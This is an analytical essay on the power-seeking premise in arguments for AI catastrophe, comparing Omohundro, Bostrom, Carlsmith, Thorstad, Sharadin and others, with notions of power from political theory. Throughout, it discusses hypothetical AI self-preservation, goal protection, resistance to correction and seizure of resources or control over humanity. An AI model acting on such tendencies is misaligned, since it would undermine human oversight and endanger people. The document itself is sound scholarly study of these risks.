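# How to state and test the power-seeking premise in arguments for AI catastrophe

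## The power-seeking premise and the two tests it must pass

The power-seeking premise is the claim, in arguments for AI catastrophe, that AI systems will seek power. Arguments that use it conclude that humans will be disempowered, meaning that nearly everyone will permanently lose power to AI systems. Defenders of the premise usually start from the idea that power is useful for any goal. Critics reply that "power" and several of the words used with it have a modest meaning in the defence and a far stronger one in the conclusion. Judging this dispute requires the original claims, the argument they support, and a way to check any particular wording of the premise.

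### Agents, goals and convergence

The premise concerns AI agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent, very roughly, as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model by itself fits this description poorly, but developers can build it into a larger program that fits much better, one that takes an objective from a user, has the model draw up a plan, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Verbs such as "want" and "seek" are used here to predict what a system will do, and don't imply that it has feelings.

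A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) illustrates the link between them with a chess program. If the program's final goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is turned off. Staying on is then an instrumental goal, which the program can have without anyone giving it a wish to survive.

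Omohundro (2008) gave the fuller version of this reasoning eight years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that even AI systems with harmless goals may behave harmfully unless they are designed with care. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Training a drive out of a system therefore does not refute his claim, which is about what happens by default.

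Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea the name it now carries, instrumental convergence, and the formulation that most later authors quote. In close paraphrase: there are several instrumental values whose attainment would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. (The sentence joins a claim about what would be useful to a claim about what agents will do.) Bostrom discussed five such values:

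- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can still work towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, because otherwise its future self will work towards something else;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions;
- technological perfection, because better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values;
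- resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project.

Bostrom attached exceptions to most of these goals. An agent may change its own goals so that others will trust its promises. One with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and one that faces equally powerful rivals, or lacks an easy way to expand, may gain too little from extra resources to justify acquiring them. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies, but few people would say they have a drive to do it.

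The same paper contains the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. Its role in the argument is to counter the objection that a very intelligent machine would automatically be wise or kind.

Power is not on Bostrom's list, and Tarsney observes that the concept plays little explicit role in either founding paper. Later authors introduced it as a heading that covers most of the listed values. An agent that survives keeps at least some power to pursue its goals, while resources, information and better reasoning add to that power. The heading is convenient, but much of the later trouble with the premise begins with it.

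### Carlsmith's six premises

Instrumental convergence is not yet an argument for catastrophe. The version that critics most often take apart comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it, and it concerns what will happen by 2070. In plain words:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people and the environment would bring. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (for advanced, planning, strategically aware).
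2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways on the inputs they meet in use than to build ones that do seek it, yet look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which problems with their objectives lead them to seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, collectively doing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
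5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 concern power-seeking. Premise 3 is about how hard power-seeking will be to avoid, premise 4 is the prediction that it will happen and do great harm, and premise 5 is the prediction that the harm will grow to disempowerment. Premise 1 refers to power only to pick out systems that understand what power would bring, and a system can understand that without acting on it. Premise 2 is about incentives, and premise 6 is a judgement on the outcome.

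Carlsmith's argument centres on power-seeking because a capable agent that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. An AI system that does not seek power can also do a great deal of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not resist correction. It is therefore much harder to see how the damage could reach an existential scale before anyone contained it. The argument cannot reach its conclusion without some version of the power-seeking premise, though Carlsmith allows that there are other reasons to worry about AI.

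Carlsmith's report also words premise 4 in two ways. In the abstract, the premise is that misaligned systems seek power "over humans". The full statement omits those two words and has the systems seeking power in unintended and high-impact ways. Carlsmith was only summarising himself in the abstract, but a defence of one wording is not automatically a defence of the other.

### The charge of equivocation

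An argument equivocates when it depends on a word whose meaning changes from one line to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stock example: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means termination in the first premise and purpose in the second.

The corresponding charge against the argument from power-seeking is easiest to see in a stripped-down version. AI systems will seek power; if AI systems seek power, humanity will lose its power to them; so humanity will lose its power to AI systems. Suppose that "seek power" has a weak sense, such as keeping useful options open, and a strong one, such as trying to take control of human affairs. Critics then assess the possible readings like this:

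| Sense of "seek power" | "AI systems will seek power" | "If they do, humanity loses power to them" | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in both lines | Plausible | Unsupported | Yes, but from an unsupported line |
| Strong in both lines | Unsupported | Plausible | Yes, but from an unsupported line |
| Weak, then strong | Plausible | Plausible | No |

Both lines look good only in the bottom row, where the conclusion does not follow. Levinstein and Rushing (2023) make a similar objection in *Robustness and Resource Control*, writing that the argument "traffics on an important ambiguity about the word 'power'". In their view, power-seeking is realistic if it means that an agent positions itself to reach its own goal whatever happens, but it threatens people if it means seeking control over resources that matter to humanity.

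Carlsmith's six premises do not equivocate as they stand, because a reader can take "power" in the same sense throughout. Any equivocation would occur between a premise and the case for believing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the leading defences of premises 3 and 4 appeal to instrumental convergence. If convergence supports only a weak claim about power and premise 4 makes a strong one, then premise 4 lacks support even though the argument is valid. This fits the view in Stoneham (2003), *On equivocation*, that a person who equivocates makes an epistemological error rather than a logical one.

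Thorstad gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The claim that he wants money is true if it means that he hopes to receive his salary each month, but it supports predicting a robbery only if it means that he wants money enough to set everything else aside, which nobody has shown.

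The example exposes a gap in the inference, but it does not show that AI systems would hold back as Thorstad does. His final values stop him, and according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a machine would have such values. A defender of the premise can therefore fairly answer that AI systems may well lack his scruples. However, this is a further claim about what developers will manage to build, and the usefulness of money or power is no evidence for it.

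### Two tests

Two tests keep the premise's different senses separate. A version of the premise passes the plausibility test if there is good reason to believe it. It passes the sufficiency test if, together with the argument's other stated premises, it yields the conclusion of human disempowerment. A version must pass both tests with its words used in the same sense. Passing the plausibility test in the weak sense and the sufficiency test in the strong sense does not meet this requirement and gives only the result in the bottom row of the table.

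Neither test is informative alone. A premise can pass the sufficiency test just by stating the conclusion. "AI systems will take permanent control of humanity" passes, but it still has to be justified. The tests also don't require certainty. Tarsney presents the argument's conclusion as a claim that building highly capable agents is catastrophically risky, and a claim about risk can rest on premises that are only likely enough to take seriously.

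A premise may also fail the sufficiency test only because the author has left another premise unstated. Take the claim that most capable AI agents will try to stay in operation until they have achieved their goals. Levinstein and Rushing, who are critics, accept something close to it. The claim doesn't imply that humans will be disempowered, since an agent might stay in operation simply by being useful to the people who run it. Tarsney names two further premises that an argument of this type needs. One is that developers will find it hard to be very confident, before deployment, that they have trained such a default tendency out of a new agent. The other is that an agent with superhuman capabilities that values power as a means would pose catastrophic risks to humanity. Once both are stated, a reader can see what the original claim was meant to contribute, and each added premise must then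 pass the plausibility test too.

The same approach applies to Carlsmith's premise 4. A trillion dollars of damage is far less than the end of human control, and Carlsmith includes premise 5 to get from one to the other. It would be a mistake to fault premise 4 for not establishing disempowerment by itself, or to accept premise 5 because one has slipped into reading premise 4 as a prediction of AI takeover.

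### What an exact statement has to fix

An exact statement of the premise settles five matters, and the sense can slip at any of them.

1. The kind of power. Power over outcomes is an agent's ability to bring about what it wants, whatever that is. Power over humans is the ability to direct what people do, or to control the resources they depend on.
2. The degree of pursuit. Drawing a salary and robbing a bank are both ways to pursue money. Bostrom's thesis is silent on how far agents will go.
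3. The inputs and the impact. A system might seek power only in circumstances it will never meet, or meet them and do little damage. Carlsmith's premise 4 specifies deployed systems, inputs they actually receive and a rough figure for the harm.
4. The number of systems. Carlsmith needs only "some", with their effects added together. Bostrom's formal statement has "many intelligent agents", while his own introduction to it has "almost any".
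5. The conditions on the agent. Omohundro wrote of advanced systems of any design, Carlsmith of APS systems. Bostrom's most dramatic examples involve a superintelligence without serious rivals, and Tarsney assumes an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own lights.

The power-seeking premise can be stated by specifying how many AI systems will seek power, under what conditions and on what inputs, as well as the kind of power, the degree to which they pursue it, and the impact. A weak version is that many planning agents will sometimes keep an option open because it helps with the task in hand. Hardly anyone would deny this, and it poses no threat. A strong version is that nearly all advanced AI systems will, in ordinary use, try to gain permanent control over humanity. That would be alarming if true, but instrumental convergence as Omohundro and Bostrom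 stated it does not establish it.

Between these extremes, a change that helps the premise pass one test often creates a problem elsewhere. For example, it is easier to believe that an agent will seek control over people if we stipulate that it has a single overriding goal, no scruples and no rivals. But anyone who relies on such an agent must also give some reason to expect that people will build and deploy one. Premises 1 and 2 do not provide that reason, because they concern APS systems in general.

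## Choosing the kind of power: over outcomes, over resources or over people

The choice between power over outcomes and power over humans comes first because it determines what would count as evidence for the power-seeking premise. Levinstein and Rushing divide the options more finely, into resource control power, goal-robust power and goal-agnostic power.

### Three notions of power

Resource control power is the ability to allocate, withhold and otherwise control resources that are valuable to humanity. Levinstein and Rushing's main example is the President of the United States, who can easily move money and goods around and can direct a great many people. They use "resources" broadly, to include oxygen, money, lithium and the ability to direct other agents' decisions and movements. The restriction to resources valuable to humanity matters because an AI system that controlled a moon of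 Jupiter might have everything it needed for its own purposes and still have no influence over humanity's fate. One that controlled all the iron on Earth would have a great deal of resource control power. An agent can have this power without using it. Someone who could become king of the world but decides not to is still powerful in this sense, though less so than a reigning king, who can direct resources more easily.

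An agent has goal-robust power when it is well placed to achieve its own goals over the long run in varying circumstances. An agent with as much of this power as possible gets what it wants "come what may". Near the end of a chess game, a player can often work out a direct route to checkmate. In the opening she can't see that far ahead, so she takes control of the centre, which will help her whatever her opponent does later. What gives an agent goal-robust power depends on its goals and abilities. Money is little help to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car makes it easier to get to work on time only for someone who can drive.

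An agent has goal-agnostic power if he will probably get what he wants, as judged by an observer who does not know what that is. The observer may think it likely that the agent wants food or social status, and unlikely that he wants the Earth to contain a prime number of carbon atoms. Two observers with different expectations about the agent's goals could therefore disagree about how much of this power he has, even if they agree about everything he is able to do.

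The presidency shows how much these notions can differ. The President has more control over resources than anyone else, but only a moderate amount of goal-agnostic power, because the office helps with some goals, such as changing the culture or cutting carbon emissions, and hinders others, such as playing professional baseball or avoiding the press. Whether the office gives a president goal-robust power depends on what they want. Levinstein and Rushing think that the overwhelming majority of people would take an easy $10 million, but that many would actively avoid becoming president.

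### From planning to control over resources

Levinstein and Rushing's argument starts from what it takes to plan. An agent that seeks goal-robust power needs four abilities:

- to tell how the world is from how it wants the world to be;
- to judge how easily a plan could go wrong;
- to work backwards from the goal by asking what must be true for the goal to come about;
- to ask the same question about each answer, until the weak points of the plan come into view.

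Their example is a traveller who wants to get to the airport. She takes the train first because she can still switch to a taxi later, whereas taking the taxi would rule out the train. Working backwards from her goal, she sees that she needs transport that arrives on time, and then that buses and taxis both depend on traffic while the train depends on track maintenance.

Levinstein and Rushing regard the pursuit of goal-robust power as fundamentally a feature of planning, because any competent planner has these abilities to some extent. An agent with a distant goal and an uncertain future will normally want a fallback. Levinstein and Rushing allow exceptions, such as an agent that prefers a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success. The claim that capable AI agents will seek goal-robust power is therefore easy to believe but fairly unremarkable.

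Levinstein and Rushing consider control over resources the most important kind of power for existential risk. If an AI system had enough of it, humanity would survive only as long as the system allowed. They give two reasons, which they call cruxes, to doubt that an agent seeking a robust plan will often want such control. First, an AI will not seek control over resources unless a robust plan for its specific goal requires it. Second, because the AI works backwards from its goal, it will value only what bears on that goal, which may exclude much of what people usually count as power.

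One of their examples is a great mathematician who wants to spend her time proving important theorems. She needs to stay alive and to have some money for food and shelter. More money would help her do this, and she would cross the street for an extra $10 million. However, she may not be willing to spend a large part of her life getting rich, because she could spend those years on mathematics.

Carlsmith uses a very similar example to argue the other side. Most people, he writes, would gain too little from devoting themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He takes this to be compatible with instrumental convergence, since people do seek power when it is easy to get. Both examples imply that what an agent pursues depends on what it must give up, so much of the disagreement about AI is about how much an advanced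 system would have to give up to gain power. The mathematician also has only one body and one lifetime. Carlsmith points out that AI systems are much easier to duplicate than brains, and a system that could run several copies of itself might have one earn money while the others proved theorems. Such a system could give up far less mathematics than she would by pursuing money.

Levinstein and Rushing's other main case is an AI whose goal is to calculate pi. If resource control were a convergent goal, we would expect this AI to try to capture silicon production and chip factories, and perhaps eventually to turn all the matter it could reach into computing hardware. They suggest two alternatives. The AI might decide that so much hardware would be vulnerable to rival AIs, alien civilisations or cosmic events, and instead seed the galaxy with engineered microorganisms that calculate pi and can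 survive in any environment. Or it might conclude that owning the factories matters less than ensuring that an economy exists that can produce materials, improve designs and survive environmental damage.

These alternatives support the claim that we can't infer an agent's methods from its goal alone, but they are less reassuring about what would happen to people. Organisms that can survive anywhere could presumably survive on Earth, where they might compete with humans for matter and energy. An AI that depends on a healthy economy has a reason to keep people prosperous, but also a reason to stop them from wrecking that economy, and controlling them might be the most reliable way to do that. Pi has no last digit, so an AI that valued every further digit would never have enough computation.

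An agent's starting capabilities matter as well as its goal. Levinstein and Rushing imagine someone who wants a Twitter account with at least a hundred thousand followers. This person could first become famous for something else, get rich and pay people to follow, learn to write scathing tweets, or take over the world and force people to follow. The best choice depends on the person's talents and means. An AI with internet access but no body and no money might want humans around to trade with, and its dependence on electricity could make a takeover difficult. Takeover would look more attractive if the AI saw humans, or another AI they might build, as a real threat to its survival, or if it needed a lot of a raw material that people also need. Carlsmith argues in a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption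 that AIs could take over the world very easily and by many different paths. If that is false, an AI faces a much more complicated trade-off.

Levinstein and Rushing conclude that unless we know an AI's goal and how the AI could robustly achieve it, we should be agnostic about the extent to which it will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. They call this "power-seeking agnosticism". Their personal estimate is still 25% that an advanced system will pursue power in such a way. They don't derive this figure from a model, so the exact number deserves little weight. But a one-in-four chance is more than enough for an argument that claims only a serious risk of catastrophe. Their agnosticism is therefore a much stronger objection to a confident prediction that AI systems will seek control than to the claim that they might.

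### Power to and power over

Political theorists have long debated a similar distinction. Some define power as getting someone else to do what you want (power-over) and others define it as an ability to act (power-to), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). Max Weber took the power-over view, defining power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Thomas Hobbes took the power-to view, describing a person's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good.

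In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl gave the best-known definition of power-over: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn where it would ordinarily go straight does have power over the drivers.

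Dahl also proposed a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A takes some action, and p₂ the probability that B responds in that way if A does not. The amount of A's power over B, for that action and that response, is

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a student, Jones, has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 99 in 100 if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

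Dahl distinguished power from its base, the resources an actor can exploit to affect what others do. A president's base includes patronage and the veto. Dahl called the base "inert" because it changes nobody's behaviour until the actor exploits it, for example by making a threat or a promise. Levinstein and Rushing's notion of resource control combines the base and the power, since it covers both owning lithium and directing people. Separating them gives a stricter standard. An AI system with a great deal of money has a base, but anyone who claims that it has power over people should explain whom it could influence, by what means, and to do what. Dahl could find no valid way to combine the number of people an actor can influence, the range of things it can get them to do, and how much it changes the probability that they do them into a single scale. The claim that an AI has "more power" than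 some group of people is therefore unclear until the author specifies these things.

On the other hand, Dahl's definition is too narrow for an argument about catastrophe. An AI system that took over the world's farmland and fresh water could leave people to starve without having to get anyone to do anything. This is the reason to count control over the resources people depend on as power over humans.

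Defenders of power-to include Hanna Pitkin, who noted that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning to be able, and concluded that power is whatever makes somebody able to do something. Peter Morriss treats power as a disposition, which a person can have without ever exercising it. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, argues that power-over depends on power-to. If A can get B to obey, A has the power to get B to obey, so power over people is one ability among many. Steven Lukes at first rejected power-to definitions because he thought they obscured the conflict involved in power, but he later accepted that power-to is the more basic concept.

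Some theorists dispute this ordering. Pamela Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), argues that power-to, like power-over, refers to social relations, and that both terms describe the same category of social facts. Morriss replies in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* that her emphasis on how much people depend on one another is a substantive point rather than a conceptual one, and does not affect the idea of power as an ability.

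The argument about AI does not depend on settling this dispute. Even if power over people is one kind of ability, evidence that an agent wants to be able to do more is not evidence that it wants that kind. Pansardi's point about interdependence does help defenders of the premise in practice, however, because an AI that relies on people for chips, electricity and permission to operate will often have to influence what they do to get what it wants. Some of that influence may be harmless, such as paying a bill.

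Goal-robust and goal-agnostic power are forms of power-to, or power over outcomes. Resource control is closer to power-over. Carlsmith's definition is a form of power-to. He describes power, roughly, as whatever tends to be useful to many different agents with many different aims, and refers readers to Turner and colleagues for a mathematical version. This is very close to goal-agnostic power. Carlsmith acknowledges that power defined this way is useful "almost by definition", and suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

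The drawback is that the definition does not mention people, whereas Carlsmith refers to power over humans in his abstract and predicts in premise 5 that humans will lose their power. His examples of unintended power-seeking include making backup copies, obtaining extra computing resources, manipulating politics, taking control of factories and overpowering humans. Each of these could help an AI achieve its objectives, but making a backup copy does not by itself give it power over anyone. Carlsmith says that not all misaligned power-seeking is particularly harmful. So someone can accept that AI systems will seek power in his broad sense and still reasonably ask which of these things they will do.

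### How each notion fares

| What the AI is said to seek | Plausibility test | Sufficiency test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-robust power | Passes for most agents that plan towards distant goals | Fails unless the agent's goal conflicts with human needs and the agent can prevail |
| Goal-agnostic power, including power in Carlsmith's broad sense | Passes for survival; less clear for great wealth; doubtful for high office | Fails unless control over people, or over what they need, is among the things sought |
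| Resource control power | Unsettled: depends on the goal and the starting capabilities | Passes if the attempt succeeds permanently and affects nearly everyone |

An AI would not seek goal-agnostic power as such because, as Levinstein and Rushing remark, it does not care about an observer's prior beliefs. The notion is mainly useful for forecasting. Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can still guess that it will want to survive. A guess that it will want some other means to its goal is only as good as the observer's view of which goals AI systems are likely to have.

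Goal-robust power needs an extra premise, but that premise does not have to be that the AI wants to control people. Tarsney describes three ways in which an AI's power might lead to catastrophe. Humanity's loss of power might itself be the catastrophe. Alternatively, the AI might use its power to achieve a final goal that is disastrous for people, such as turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Or its best means of gaining power might be disastrous, for example if it killed or enslaved people to prevent them from threatening it. In the paperclip case, the AI might have no interest in controlling humans at all. By the end it would control everything they depend on, but only because it had used those things for its own purposes. An argument for catastrophe can therefore start from power over outcomes, provided that it also defends the claim that the AI's goal would conflict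 with human needs in this way. (Bales distinguishes several forms of disempowerment, and not all of them need be equally bad.)

### Control as a standard means

Defenders of the premise can reply to Levinstein and Rushing that control over resources and people is a standard means of achieving ambitious goals. Carlsmith argues that if control over things like money, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence would help an AI system pursue its objectives, we should expect a sufficiently sophisticated and strategically aware planner to take this into account. He adds that such resources are in fact useful for a very wide variety of objectives.

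Carlsmith supports this with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated environment. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team was directly rewarded for touching the movable blocks and ramps, but both learned to control them. The hiders learned to lock a ramp inside their own room before the seekers could reach it. They had no obvious direct use for the ramp, but the seekers could have used it to get past their defences. So an agent can sometimes make its plan more robust by taking away something that an opposing agent needs. The experiment is limited evidence about advanced AI, however. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple, that it is unclear how much planning these agents did, and that the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

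Large projects usually require energy, money and labour, as the defenders say, but the people who run them mostly get these things by buying, hiring and persuading, and an AI could do the same. To get from the usefulness of resources to power over humans, the defenders need four further claims. First, the AI's goal must be one for which more resources remain valuable even after it has a lot of them, as with calculating pi but not with designing one bridge. Second, people must depend on those resources and have no equally good substitute elsewhere. Third, seizing control must look better to the AI than trading, after it has allowed for the resources and effort required and the chance of failure. Fourth, the AI's objectives must not rule out such behaviour. Carlsmith himself notes that they can specify which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable.

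The reply is stronger if humans would oppose the AI. People who would try to stop an AI from achieving its goal threaten any plan it makes, so controlling them would make its plans more robust. This directly connects goal-robust power to power over humans. But it applies only if people would oppose the AI's goal or want to shut the AI down for some other reason, so the defender must also argue that developers will build and deploy such an AI.

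With these additions, the premise might be that AI agents will tend to seek control over people if they have open-ended goals that people would resist, no scruples about taking control, and the ability to take it with little effort or risk. This is much easier to believe than the same prediction about AI agents in general, because it covers only agents that meet these conditions.

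## From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

The second choice in stating the power-seeking premise is how strongly the AI will pursue power, meaning how much control over resources it will seek and how much it will sacrifice to gain that control. Arguments on this point usually start from the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, so the first step is to clarify what "useful" means.

### What it takes to promote a goal

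An action "promotes" a goal, as philosophers use the word, when it helps to bring the goal about. Most philosophers hold that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin uses this idea to reconstruct Bostrom's argument. In his reconstruction, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have, so almost any such agent has an instrumental reason to do it. Sharadin accepts the link between promotion and reasons and grants that such a reason would be dangerous for people, but he denies that acting to acquire extreme levels of resources would promote almost any goal such an agent might have.

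He admits that the claim is tempting. Someone with more energy than she can use can sell the surplus and buy whatever does help with her goal, so more always seems better. Whether it is depends on what it means to promote a goal. On the most common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more probable than some baseline, but the right baseline is hard to find.

One proposal is to use the probability of success just before the agent acts. Sharadin tests it on Artie, an academic who wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that Artie will publish regularly, which would give him a 95% chance of tenure. There is a 10% chance that he will publish sporadically (75% chance of tenure) and a 2% chance that he will never publish (0.1% chance of tenure). Before he chooses, his overall chance of tenure is

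0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

If Artie then publishes sporadically, his chance drops to 0.75. By this baseline he has worked against his own goal, which is absurd, because he has done far better than if he had published nothing. Other baselines have similar problems. For example, if we compare each action with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even when it is the only way to achieve it.

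Sharadin's solution is to compare each action with a stated alternative. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if and only if

P(G | A) > P(G | B)

Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes Artie's goal, and publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not.

So Bostrom's claim also has to specify what acquiring resources is being compared with. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but the reason this gives an agent is dangerous only when the agent has to choose between those two options. Sharadin compares it to Brett, who has a reason, almost whatever he wants, to cook and eat people rather than poison. People need to fear him only if he is likely to face that choice. An AI could usually settle for a moderate amount of resources, and Sharadin remarks that we could make sure it has that option by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial,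 a basic income.

The dangerous kind of reason to seek power would be a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones. Sharadin argues that a great many goals provide no such reason. For example, he is as likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum with one dollar as with a million, and great wealth would defeat the goal of belonging to the middle class.

On a rival account, based on fit, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If someone wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain she counts improves the match, but an extra dollar does not. Sharadin concludes that this account doesn't support dangerous convergence either. This is unsurprising, because fit by itself leaves out most ordinary means. Buying a train ticket to Paris makes the traveller's arrival more probable, but it doesn't make the world more like one in which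 she is there. Sharadin notes that defenders of fit usually add probability to their account, which brings back the comparison between extreme and moderate resources.

Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which extra resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that superintelligent agents typically have such goals. He adds that, as with Levinstein and Rushing's mathematician, extreme resources may be worth having but not worth pursuing, because pursuing them is harder and can fail in more devastating ways.

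That last point gets weaker as agents become more capable, since a very capable agent might find the pursuit easy and safe. Sharadin also argues against a claim about almost any goal, whereas Bostrom's formal statement requires only a wide range of goals. There could be a wide range of open-ended goals even if goals like buying gum outnumber them, and developers are unlikely to spend heavily on an AI that buys gum. Sharadin says that an agent would be scary if it had an open-ended goal that extreme resources promoted. His argument therefore stops a defender of the premise from inferring danger from total ignorance about an AI's goals, but the defender can still argue from the goals that developers are likely to give their systems.

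### Thorstad's three claims

An agent can also have a reason that is too weak to affect what it does. Sharadin thinks that any reasons to acquire extreme resources are probably very weak, although his argument concerns only whether they exist. Thorstad takes the matter further by separating three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together. In close paraphrase:

1. Goal Realization: there are several values whose attainment would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of goals and situations.
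2. Goal Pursuit: there are several values that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: there are several values that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue to such a degree that, if successful, the pursuit would permanently disempower humanity and so be an existential catastrophe.

"Values" here are instrumental values, such as survival or resources.

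Goal Realization is about what would serve an agent's goals, while Goal Pursuit is a prediction about what agents will do. Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization because an agent usually has several goals, as Thorstad's bank example showed. He also mentions, but sets aside, the worry that AI systems may not be well described as optimising goals at all.

Bostrom states the first claim and infers the second from it. Thorstad points out that many later definitions contain only the first. Leonard Dung, who has argued that AI will disempower humanity in the near term, defines instrumental convergence as the claim that certain goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales define it as the claim that some instrumental goals, such as survival, resource acquisition and technological development, are useful for almost any final goal. "Almost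 any" covers more goals than "a wide range", but neither definition includes a prediction about behaviour. Anyone who uses them to predict that AI systems will seek power needs a further argument.

One way to supply it is to assume that an AI optimises for a fixed set of final goals and adopts any means whose expected benefits for those goals outweigh the expected harms to them. Scruples will then restrain the AI only if they are among its final goals, and Goal Pursuit will follow from Goal Realization whenever the harms are small enough. But human motivation looks more like a mixture of competing dispositions, many of which can hold a person back from seeking power. An AI with a similar mixture would be harder to predict, and its dispositions might or might not favour people.

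Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about degree. Goal Pursuit is true of people who work for a monthly salary. Thorstad observes that far fewer people pursue great power in ways that significantly harm others, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because people wouldn't expect to succeed, but also because most find world domination unappealing.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) had already used the same distinctions to criticise mathematical arguments for power-seeking. Tarsney answered that paper in June 2025. He agrees that the existing literature lacks a satisfactory general argument for convergence on power, but he thinks there is something importantly right about the idea. His own results assume that agents maximise expected utility, and they imply that an agent will accept a small enough risk to reach a position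 that offers it more power of every kind.

This supports Goal Pursuit but doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because an agent that would run a small risk for more power may still refuse to make a large sacrifice for it, and the agent might consider human disempowerment a large sacrifice. Tarsney measures convergence by how likely an agent is to choose the more powerful of two options, not by how much it would sacrifice. He also says that he is defending only one premise of the argument and is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, since it is unclear whether reliably removing undesirable tendencies from AI systems will be hard.

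### The argument from misalignment

The difficulty of removing such tendencies is central to the most common informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad reconstructs it from the work of Carlsmith, Dung, and Ngo and Bales. He gives it two premises:

- Misaligned Deployment: before long, humanity will build and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents.
- Misaligned Disempowerment: there are several values that misaligned agents would probably pursue to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

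Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is supposed to follow from the two premises. Whether both are believable depends on the meaning of "misaligned", which writers define differently. Ngo and Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Carlsmith uses the term for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Dung calls a model misaligned if it does not pursue the goals its designers want it to have.

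A system can be only slightly misaligned under any of these definitions. Thorstad's example is one that places slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. If misalignment includes cases like this, Misaligned Deployment is very probably true, but we have no reason to accept Misaligned Disempowerment. Proponents of the argument must identify a kind of misalignment severe enough to make Misaligned Disempowerment believable, then show that developers will deploy agents misaligned in that way. Thorstad suggests two candidates. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent assigns much less disvalue to some types of human disempowerment than it should. In rapid swamping, an agent values some goal so highly that a feasible amount of success would outweigh the disvalue it assigns to human disempowerment.

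A simple comparison helps to separate them. Let *d* be the disvalue that an agent assigns to human disempowerment. Let *g* be the extra value that it expects from taking control rather than following its best peaceful alternative. If taking control were certain to work and cost nothing else, the agent would prefer it when

*g* > *d*

Underweighting makes *d* too small, and swamping makes *g* large if the agent can achieve much more of its goal by taking control. Neither alone is enough to make the agent disempower people. Suppose *d* should be a million but is only a thousand. The agent badly underweights disempowerment, but it will still leave people alone if taking control would gain it only ten. An agent that cares a great deal about calculating pi also has no motive to disempower anyone if it can calculate just as many digits by buying computers. Sharadin's point about alternatives therefore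 applies here too, and a defender has to compare taking control with what the agent could achieve without it.

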